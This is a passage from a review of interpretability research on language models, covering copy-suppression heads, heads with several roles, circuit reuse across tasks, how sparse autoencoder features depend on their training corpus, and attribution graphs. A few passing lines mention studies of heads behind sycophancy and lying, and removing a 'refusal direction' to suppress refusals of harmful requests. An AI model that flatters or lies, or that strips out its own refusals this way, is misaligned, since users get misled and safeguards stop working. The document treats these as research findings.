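To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything else the head does. It restricts the head in two ways. The head can respond only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considers likeliest to come next, and for each of these it can only lower that token's own logit. Their score compares this ablation with one that removes the head's direct contribution to the output entirely:

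effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression left) / D(head replaced by its average)

D is the average KL divergence from the model's normal output, so a score of 100% would mean that copy suppression accounts for everything the head contributes directly.

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Only on which tokens the head responds to | 95.2% |
| Only on what it writes about them | 81.1% |
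| Both | 76.9% |

The remaining 23.1% means that the average divergence with only copy suppression left is 23.1% of what it is without the head. It is not the share of text on which the head does another job. Most of this gap comes from restricting what the head writes. The head may also lower the logits of related words, which would be a small extension of copy suppression, or it may do something unrelated. The score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. In the 1% of completions where the head matters most, copy suppression explains 88.1% of its effect.

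The ablation also keeps the head's real attention to the remaining tokens, so it doesn't test any account of how strongly the head will respond in a given sentence. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict this precisely. Their claim still has a much wider range than the IOI account, because it covers the kind of text the model was trained on.

### When a wider role makes the task claim false

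In the IOI account, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the name it attends to. This is correct but partial, because the head does so as one instance of a general behaviour, copy suppression. When a sequence of random tokens is repeated, for instance, the head suppresses the token that would continue the repetition, even though there are no names to move. In a comparison of many heads, it scored highest both on this test and on suppressing names in IOI.

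A claim about why the head attends to names would be false if it left out the wider role, even on the original templates. The head attends to a name because the name movers have started to predict it, not because it is a name, so its response should change when the name movers are disabled, and it does. The two negative heads then have less to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to these two. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues saw so little change when they disabled all three name movers. The explanation is incomplete because the negative heads also respond to something in the name movers' output besides the predicted token.

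Researchers may also have misinterpreted head 10.7 on another task. When a prompt contains a false statement, some heads make the model more likely to give the true answer, and earlier work called them factual recall heads. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that head 10.7 may instead suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied statement is false. Both descriptions fit the head's behavior on prompts that contain a falsehood. A prompt containing a true statement can distinguish them, because a head that suppresses copying would also make the model less likely to repeat that statement.

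A name taken from one task can also be too broad. Wang and colleagues left open what the induction heads' position signal contains. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that it mainly records whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". They replaced the output of the two attention layers that contain these heads with the output from altered prompts. This preserved 93% of the logit difference when the altered prompts had different names and added text before and between them, but 43% when the only change was from "and" to "alongside". All 15 IOI templates join the names with "and", so the original experiments could not have revealed this. The name "position signal" suggests that the heads send the same signal for any pair of names, which this result contradicts.

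Work on larger models has found similar cases. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, converted the outputs of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into words. Head 16.25 writes words like "cities" when the prompt asks for the capital of Japan, and words like "companies" when it asks which company makes a product. The head seems to write the category of answer that the prompt requires, though someone who had studied only capitals might have called it a city head. It may not do this for every task, since other heads write the category for tasks such as finding antonyms.

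### Heads with unrelated roles

Some heads do several things that no single description covers. *Successor heads* turn an item in an ordered list into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, using eight lists of numbers, days, months, letters and similar items. A head qualified if, for more than half of the items, it raised the logit of the next item more than the logit of any other item in the list.

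Testing a head only on ordered lists can't show what else it does. Gould and colleagues therefore measured the effect of the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0, on 128 random passages from The Pile, the model's training text. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total reduction in the model's loss. Completing acronyms, copying earlier tokens and predicting later items in a sequence together accounted for 33.1%. In one passage, for example, the head helped the model begin the acronym after "Medical Research Council Technology (" with "MR". The remaining 28.7% of the reduction fitted none of these categories.

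Head 12.0 does increment numbers and days, but its role in acronyms means that this isn't all it does, and that removing it wouldn't affect only counting. Two roles can also apply to the same input. Gould and colleagues point out that a model might follow "the First Limited Corporation" with either "Second" or "FLC". On text like that, ablating the head would remove both contributions at once. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) observes that ablating a head with several functions shows that the head matters but not which function was responsible.

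Heads like this seem to be common. Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a small number of features, on the attention layers of GPT-2 small. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features that the head's output contributes to most. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

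This estimate is rough because ten features are a small sample, the researchers judged by eye whether features were related, and an autoencoder can learn misleading features. They may also have missed a pattern connecting features that look unrelated, as copy suppression connects negative name movers with the suppression of repeated random tokens. Conversely, a head with ten similar features could have another role that none of them show.

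They checked one head, 10.2, without using the autoencoders. It appeared to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to predict the random-looking characters (base64 text) at the end of web addresses. They wrote a dataset for each behaviour and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on both behaviours, so it has at least these two roles.

In a much larger model, the number of roles a head seems to have depends on how one counts them. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended as the model processed passages from four novels. He divided attention into 12 operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. Excluding tokens that heads attend to by default, the median head's most common operation accounted for only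 23% of its attention, and he classed 1,005 heads as diffuse. But when he grouped the operations into four families, 191 heads directed nearly all of their remaining attention to nearby tokens. These figures describe where heads attend, not how they affect the output, and a head that attends to many places could still have one effect.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to giving each attention head a single name in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They split a head's weights into separate directions and had a language model describe the text that activates each one. In Llama 3.2-1B, head 11.25 has directions for holidays and seasonal events, and others for places and affiliations. Removing one of the holiday directions weakened the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", so that direction at least affects what the head does. The descriptions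 are weaker evidence because, as Cho and colleagues note, automated methods like this one can produce plausible descriptions even of random directions.

Studies of several tasks can find additional roles for a component, but only in the tasks they include. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports attention heads in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 that help with several kinds of relation between words and several language pairs. It tested only some relations because the dataset doesn't label every clue that a translator might use.

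### Components that are silent on the task

An account limited to one task can also leave out components that do nothing on that task but become active on other inputs. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares IOI with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 medium. The Colored Objects prompt lists three objects with their colours, and the model must give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. The mover heads that copy a name in IOI also copy a colour in Colored Objects, and the heads that detect repeated names also detect the repeated object.

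The main differences between the two tasks were in the middle of the circuit. On IOI, three inhibition heads and negative mover head 19.1 suppress the wrong name. On Colored Objects, head 19.1 mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is doing nothing. The inhibition heads were active but didn't favour the wrong colours over the right one, and patching them slightly improved the model's answers. Three other heads provided most of the signal that determined which colour the mover heads copied.

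A list of the components GPT-2 medium uses for Colored Objects can leave out head 19.1 and still be accurate. A list of everything the model uses to choose between words in a prompt would have to include it, because head 19.1 has a large effect on IOI. Leaving out a component can also make a claim false on the task itself, if the component is inactive on most of the task's prompts but not all of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected something like this when the IOI circuit failed on prompts involving kisses and necklaces.

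To see whether the unused part of the IOI circuit could work on Colored Objects, the researchers made the inhibition heads and head 19.1 attend to the two wrong colours. The model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the IOI account predicts. This is good evidence that the mover heads respond to inhibition in the same way on both tasks, but not that the model could have solved Colored Objects this way by itself, because the researchers had to identify the wrong colours for it.

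Many heads are routinely inactive on some queries. Oskin counted a head as abstaining on a query if at least 90% of its attention went to tokens that heads attend to by default when they aren't contributing, such as the first token. A quarter of Mistral-7B's heads abstained on at least 22.6% of queries. A head that abstains on every prompt in a narrow dataset may therefore be an ordinary head whose function isn't needed for those prompts.

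### Shared components without a shared role

An overlap of 78% is less impressive if circuits for unrelated tasks overlap as much. In five models studied by Li and Subramani (2026), circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when the same search method found both, while circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 when different methods found them. The search method therefore affected which components were included more than the task did.

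In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, which ranged from addition to school science questions. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which may do general work that any task requires. Of the three attention heads, one attended mainly to the first token and the other two to tokens relevant to the task. Li and Subramani conclude that tasks can share a component without sharing an algorithm.

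However, the evidence for reuse in GPT-2 medium is stronger than a count of shared components alone would be. It covers only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks can't have inflated the overlap, and it includes what the heads attend to and how they respond to intervention. The researchers also mention that the circuit for another task, Greater-Than, has almost nothing in common with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

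Newer studies look for shared heads in larger models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identifies heads that are important for both sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and lying, using different content for each. In the largest models it covers, the shared heads were enough to produce the behaviour, but other heads could also produce it. Ablating the shared heads would therefore be a poor test of whether they contribute to it.

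Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of shared heads. On average, 73% of the heads whose output named the task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so both when the prompt gave instructions and when it gave examples. Copying their activations from either kind of prompt into a bare prompt such as "Japan:" had similar effects on accuracy. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not have the same effect, although the two tasks share some of these heads. The criterion for counting a head was loose, requiring only one suitable word among its top ten on a tenth of the prompts, but the comparison distinguishes whether tasks use the same head from whether that head contributes the same information.

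### Roles that depend on the other heads

A head's importance can depend on which other heads are running, as well as on the text. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every head in four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They tuned the gates to make the model predict the right answers, once with a slight pressure to keep heads on and once with a slight pressure to turn them off. A head that stays on under pressure to turn off is *facilitating*, one that turns off under pressure to stay on is *interfering*, and one that follows the pressure both times is *irrelevant*.

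They repeated this ten times for each model and dataset, starting from different random values. The table shows the percentage of heads that were facilitating, as a range across the four models.

| Dataset | In at least one run | In every run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 68–73% | 0.7–1.5% |
| Common sense | 57–75% | 3–19% |
| Mathematics | 74–81% | 18–38% |

Most heads can thus be part of some set that does the task, but few are part of every such set. Nam and colleagues describe head roles as context-dependent, meaning that a head's role depends on the other heads. Each group of ten runs used the same model and data, so the differences between runs are not evidence that a head's role changes with the input. They are a reason to distrust the label "irrelevant" after a single search, which may have found only one of several sets of heads that can do the task.

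In a second experiment, they tuned the gates of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to disable either learning from examples or following instructions while preserving the other. They tuned on five simple tasks and tested on a sixth. When they disabled following instructions, accuracy at forming plurals fell from 98% to 0% with instructions but only from 98% to 92% with examples. Disabling learning from examples separated the two abilities poorly on this task, as accuracy with instructions fell to 21%.

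This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of prompt share most of the heads that name the task. The gates only have to turn off a few heads that are required for one kind of prompt but not the other, and the heads that name the task are only some of those the model uses.

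## Curated datasets and natural text

Researchers often infer what a component does from the text that activates it most, but their conclusion can depend on which text they search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT, an early language model from Google, represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and found the sentences that gave it the highest values. They searched four collections separately: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels, with 624,712 sentences in all.

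For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked what particular songs mean. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. The top sentences from the novels were about people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. The three lists suggest clear but unrelated labels for the neuron.

Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the vector space produced patterns 82% of the time, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

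Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The collections occupy different regions of the vector space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction differ from one collection to another. Within a region, neighbouring sentences tend to be about similar things, so the ones farthest along any direction often resemble one another. People also see patterns that aren't there, some more readily than others.

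The top sentences can also be outliers. On Quora, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Dr. Dre song appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers.

Some directions seem to have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. About 1.6% showed the same trend in all four collections, far more than chance would produce but a small fraction of the trends found in any one collection.

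Natural text from a single source can mislead, even though nobody wrote it for an experiment. Curated prompts create further problems because they cover much less of the language.

### Cues that always agree

Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model could find the answer in several ways. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) distinguish three in *Mixing Mechanisms*:

- A *positional* mechanism notes that "pie" is in the second pair and outputs the person in the second pair.
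- A *lexical* mechanism looks for the pair that contains "pie" and outputs the person in it.
- A *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer to "Ann" itself, which an earlier step has already retrieved.

All three give "Ann", and they agree on every ordinary prompt of this kind, so we can't tell from the model's answers which one it uses. To distinguish them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the activations at the last token from one prompt into another. For example, the first prompt might list Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and ask what Tim loves. The second lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves.

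If the activations copied from the second prompt carry a position, the model should now answer "jam", from the second pair of the first prompt. It should answer "ale" if they carry the word "Ann", "pie" if they carry a pointer to "pie", and still "tea" if they carry nothing relevant. Templates in which these cues always agree can't show which cue the activations carry, however many names and foods they include.

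### Mechanisms that short prompts don't reveal

Earlier studies of such prompts mostly used two or three pairs and concluded that models rely on position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups. In a small Gemma model, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

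The positional account was therefore reasonable for short lists but wrong as an account of how models keep track of who loves what. Testing more short prompts would not have revealed the error. An account combining all three mechanisms matched the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement, and it continued to work with open-ended text between the groups. That setting is closer to natural text, although the groups themselves were still inserted.

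### Labels based on the strongest activations

A collection of texts that activate a feature leaves out similar texts that fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such failures in features learned by sparse autoencoders. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it, mostly those with the strongest activations, and asked for ten similar passages. They measured how many of the new passages activated the feature.

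Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B that had scored highly on a standard test of interpretability, most were active on more than half of the new passages, but 82 were not, and 23 of those were active on no more than a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't seem to explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it.

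A feature labeled "harmful requests" might thus respond to only some harmful requests, and an account based on it would cover only those. These figures may understate the problem, because Tian and colleagues left out features too rare to supply 15 passages from 2 million tokens of text.

### Rare concepts

A feature can also look much more precise on a curated dataset than it is on natural text. Suppose that it fires on 95% of the texts that contain a concept and on 1% of those that don't. If a fraction p of all texts contain the concept, the fraction of firings that are correct is

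0.95p / (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p))

| Texts that contain the concept | Firings that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

If 1 in 1,000 texts contains the concept, a million texts include 1,000 with it, and the feature fires on 950 of them. It also fires on 9,990 of the other 999,000, so only 950 of its 10,940 firings are correct. The feature is the same in every row. It detects the concept as reliably in natural text as in a balanced dataset, but in natural text its firing is much weaker evidence that the concept is present.

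If 1 in 1,000 texts contains the concept, 90% of the feature's firings will be correct only if it fires on no more than about one in 9,500 of the texts without the concept. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a researcher would need to test about 28,000 such texts and find no false firings. A balanced dataset of a few hundred examples is far too small to show this.

The calculation also assumes that the 1% rate stays the same outside the dataset, and it may not. Curated negative examples are usually all of one kind, such as harmless instructions to compare with harmful ones. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) ranks the features of a small chat model by how differently they respond to those two kinds of instruction. For one autoencoder, a quick inspection of real chat logs showed that the second-ranked feature fired most strongly on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Someone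 who had seen only the instructions might have called it a harm feature.

Unfamiliar text may raise the rate too. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) report in *At the Edge of Understanding* that typos and prompts designed to defeat safety training make models activate more features, many of them spurious.

The same reasoning applies to attention heads. If IOI-like sentences are rare, most of what a name mover head does on natural text happens in other kinds of sentences. McDougall and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on copy suppression by studying their head on natural text from the start.

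### Induction heads on natural text

Some results from artificial prompts carry over to natural text. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) used 2,000 sequences of random tokens to look for induction heads. Each sequence contained a pair A B and ended with a second A, so copying the token that followed the first A would predict B. Xu selected heads that gave the earlier B at least 50 times the attention it would get if they attended equally to every position.

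In OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, four of the 256 heads met this standard. Ablating them lowered accuracy on the artificial sequences from 4.8% to zero, while ablating four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.3%. Xu repeated the ablation on OpenWebText, at positions where the correct next token had already occurred in the passage. Accuracy fell 7.5 times as much as with random heads, and the logit of the correct token fell 13.5 times as much. In Pythia 410M, ablating the heads found on artificial sequences also worsened predictions at such positions.

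This is good evidence that the heads matter in real text, where the contrast with random heads is larger than the 1.4-fold difference on the artificial sequences. The exact ratios are less certain because each comparison used only one random set of heads. In a check with a looser selection rule, OLMoE's accuracy on the artificial sequences ranged from 3.9% to 15.6% depending on which random set was used.

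The test includes only positions where the correct next token had already occurred, so copying some earlier token would always be right. It leaves out cases in which A B occurred earlier and A occurs again, but something other than B follows. In those cases, an induction head would push the model towards a mistake. In terms of the rarity calculation, the test resembles measuring how a feature behaves when the concept is present, without checking whether it also fires when the concept is absent.

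The filter is also looser than the definition of induction, so some of the tested positions may have had little to do with the A B … A pattern. For example, a word like "the" has usually occurred earlier in a passage, and a model can often predict it from grammar alone. Xu tested no other positions, so the result doesn't show how much of the heads' total effect on natural text comes from induction. Gould and colleagues measured the equivalent share for their successor head.

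### Features that depend on the training corpus

A circuit account that uses sparse autoencoder features depends on the text used to train the autoencoder, as well as on the prompts. The autoencoder may have no features for concepts that are rare in its training text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) call this "feature blindness" in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*.

They tested two autoencoders, one they had trained on educational web pages for a Qwen model and an existing one for a Llama model. For each specialized kind of text, they then trained 1,024 extra features to capture what the original autoencoder had missed. The table shows the fraction of the variance in the model's activations that each version explained, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

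| Text | Qwen, original | Qwen, with extra features | Llama, original | Llama, with extra features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.717–0.719 | 0.672 | 0.671–0.676 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

The Llama autoencoder did almost as well on Russian as on general web text, but the Qwen one did much worse. Researchers therefore have to measure how far features extend for each autoencoder and each kind of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a similar advantage in reconstructing medical text for autoencoders trained only on such text.

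The loss is sometimes small. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on general text for six models and tested the autoencoders on chatbot conversations. They report that the change of text increased the unexplained variance by only about 5%, and by less for the Qwen models, whose training had included many conversations.

But an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well on average and still miss a concept. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two autoencoders of the same size for the same chat model, one trained on web text and the other on chat logs. On chat logs, they explained similar shares of the variance, 75% and 81% respectively. The researchers then used each to reconstruct the *refusal direction*, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. A single feature from the chat autoencoder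 did this better than 32 from the web one. The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an autoencoder to devote a feature to them.

The information may still be there, spread over many features. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues combined 64 features learned from general text into an imperfect copy of the refusal direction. Removing this copy from the model's activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests about as well as removing the real direction did. But 64 features that each contribute a little are much less helpful than one for reading a circuit.

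The corpus also affects which features an autoencoder learns, but so does the random seed used to initialize it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two large autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, although just their seeds differed. Any comparison between corpora therefore needs a baseline in which only the seed differs. For GPT-2 small, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports that 55% to 83% of features matched when only the seed differed, compared with 6% to 29% when the corpus differed. The 6% came from comparing simple children's stories with a broad web corpus.

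Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder first recovers the features most common in its training text. Autoencoders trained on different corpora should then share the features common in both. In two models that turn text into vectors, 26% to 59% of features matched across corpora, and common features matched more often.

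If the theory is right, a larger autoencoder or a more relevant corpus should recover rarer concepts. But neither would separate two features that always occur together in the training text, because nothing in that text distinguishes them. Cues that always agree in a template pose the same problem.

Another possible remedy is to train on text that the model itself generates, but results so far are mixed. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that this made features more consistent across seeds than training on instruction datasets did. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features matched, compared with 13% to 22% for the instruction datasets. In the other models they tested, however, ordinary web corpora generally did slightly better than self-generated text.

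A feature that fits one dataset well may fail on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested features that seemed to track whether a question is answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently to other kinds of questions.

### When curated evidence carries over

The conditions under which a claim carries over to natural text depend on whether it starts from a type of input or from a component. "In sentences of this form, these heads copy the name" starts from a type of input. It can carry over even if such sentences are rare, provided that the cues in natural sentences are related as they were in the prompts and no other mechanism takes over when the text is longer or messier. If two cues always agree in both the prompts and natural text, an account that names the wrong one will still predict the model's answers but give the wrong reason for them. An account that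 uses learned features also requires an autoencoder trained on text with enough examples of the relevant concepts.

Researchers can test such a claim by repeating their interventions on natural sentences. They should select these sentences by form, not by the correct next word or whether the model succeeds. For induction, they would take every position where the current token has appeared earlier in the text, whatever comes next.

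The claim "this feature detects harmful requests" starts from the component, so it should be tested on a different sample, made up of natural text on which the feature is active. The sample should include weak activations, and it should come from several sources, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. The proportion of correct activations in that sample already reflects how rare harmful requests are in those sources. Curated prompts are still useful for learning why the feature activates, because a researcher can change one cue at a time.

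## From one prompt's attribution graph to a class of behaviour

The studies described so far mostly use hundreds of prompts or more, but much recent work on larger models starts from one. Researchers trace how the model produced a single output and draw the result as an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are mostly features and whose edges are the influences between them. They may then describe the finding in general terms, for instance that the model plans its rhymes in advance, although a graph can be accurate for its own prompt and apply to few others.

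### Building the graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses its features to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. In their *cross-layer* version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token.

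Building a graph for a particular prompt then takes four steps, and each one ties the graph to that prompt:

1. **Replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features.** The set of available features is the same for every prompt, but the graph includes only those that are active on this one.
2. **Freeze attention and normalization.** Attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, keep the values they had on this prompt. Each feature's input then becomes a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. On another prompt, the heads would attend to different positions and the contributions would change.
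3. **Add error terms.** The features never reproduce an MLP block's output perfectly, so the researchers add whatever is missing at each layer and token position. They calculate these corrections for this prompt and can't interpret them.
4. **Prune the graph.** They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the chosen output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. A feature that has little influence here may matter a great deal on another prompt.

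The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s is on this prompt and w(s → t) is how strongly its output reaches t, given the frozen attention patterns. Both factors can change with the prompt.

The error terms guarantee that the simplified model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is correct. Ameisen and colleagues also tested transcoders without error terms or frozen values. In an 18-layer model, the best transcoder led to the same top token as the original model on only 50% of prompts randomly chosen from those the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

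They compare the simplified model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point. The line 6x − 9, for example, touches the curve x² at x = 3. At x = 4 it gives 15 instead of 16, and at x = 10 it gives 51 instead of 100.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

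In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the two-step route in the original model by pushing groups of features to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers also took California features from a graph they built for the same question about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

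These interventions are better evidence than the graph because they change the real model. The researchers also chose their feature groups before seeing the effects, which reduces the risk that the groups fit only in hindsight.

### What the graph misses

Freezing attention hides why a head attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promotes the later one, not how induction heads came to attend to it. A graph for an IOI prompt would probably have the same gap, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

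The graph also normally omits inactive features, even when an explanation may depend on them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers may require knowing what turned these features off. On unusual text, error terms can dominate the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

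The features can also be too specific to show what different prompts have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Two graphs with different features may therefore describe the same mechanism, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the generalization they observe as a lower bound.

An attribution graph predicts the effects of interventions imperfectly, even on the prompt it was built from. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later.

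Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and a "biased sample".

### Four claims about the same behaviour

A single graph can lead people to make claims of very different strength.

| Claim | In the Dallas example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
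| This output came about this way. | On this prompt, the model reached "Austin" partly through "Texas". | Interventions on this prompt in the original model |
| The model can work this way. | It can find a capital by first identifying the state. | One well-supported case |
| It usually works this way for a class of prompts. | It does so on most prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a city. | A defined class, a random sample from it, and a test of the mechanism on each sampled prompt |
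| It always works this way for the class. | It does so on every such prompt. | A test of every prompt in the class, or a proof |

The Dallas experiments support the first two claims. The second follows from the first, because the model can do whatever it did on this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues claim no more than this when they call their cases "existence proofs". The Oakland graph adds a second case but is little evidence of how common the mechanism is. For less familiar cities, the model might not identify the state, and for some famous ones the shortcut might be enough.

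Their study of rhyming shows why a claim about what a model can do needs different evidence from a claim about what it usually does. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed how the second line ended. The researchers then randomly sampled 25 poems and activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

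If that means 35 of 50 attempts, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 81%, and the true uncertainty is somewhat greater because each poem was used twice. This rate measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers have inserted, so it doesn't show how often the model forms one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words. *What's the plan?* (2026) studies rhyming in more models, which tests how broadly the claim holds across systems.

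### Repeating an intervention on other prompts

A direct way to widen a claim is to take features from one prompt and test them on others. Lindsey and colleagues did this with prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found a group of synonym features on an English prompt that asked for a synonym instead. When they suppressed the antonym features and activated the synonym features, the model gave a synonym in the right language for all three prompts. They had to raise the synonym features to six times their activity on the English synonym prompt, though the output began to change at about four times in every language.

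The same prompts show how pruning can hide what graphs have in common. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Someone comparing only the pruned graphs would have missed half the shared features.

Addition allows a more complete test because the class is small enough to enumerate. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99. This exposed several mistakes in labels based on examples of text. For instance, the researchers had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and so not for 7 + 8.

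That feature is also active far outside arithmetic prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found it in astronomical tables, accounts and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model can use the same feature in very different settings. Because the researchers found these settings by searching for text on which the feature was active, the examples don't show how often the model adds this way when a text requires addition.

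### Weights that don't depend on the prompt

A transcoder also has fixed weights between its features, which can be examined without choosing prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found them hard to interpret on their own. Because millions of features write to the same residual stream, many pairs have large weights between them but are never active together, so the connection has no effect in practice.

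One of their solutions is to adjust each weight by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)]
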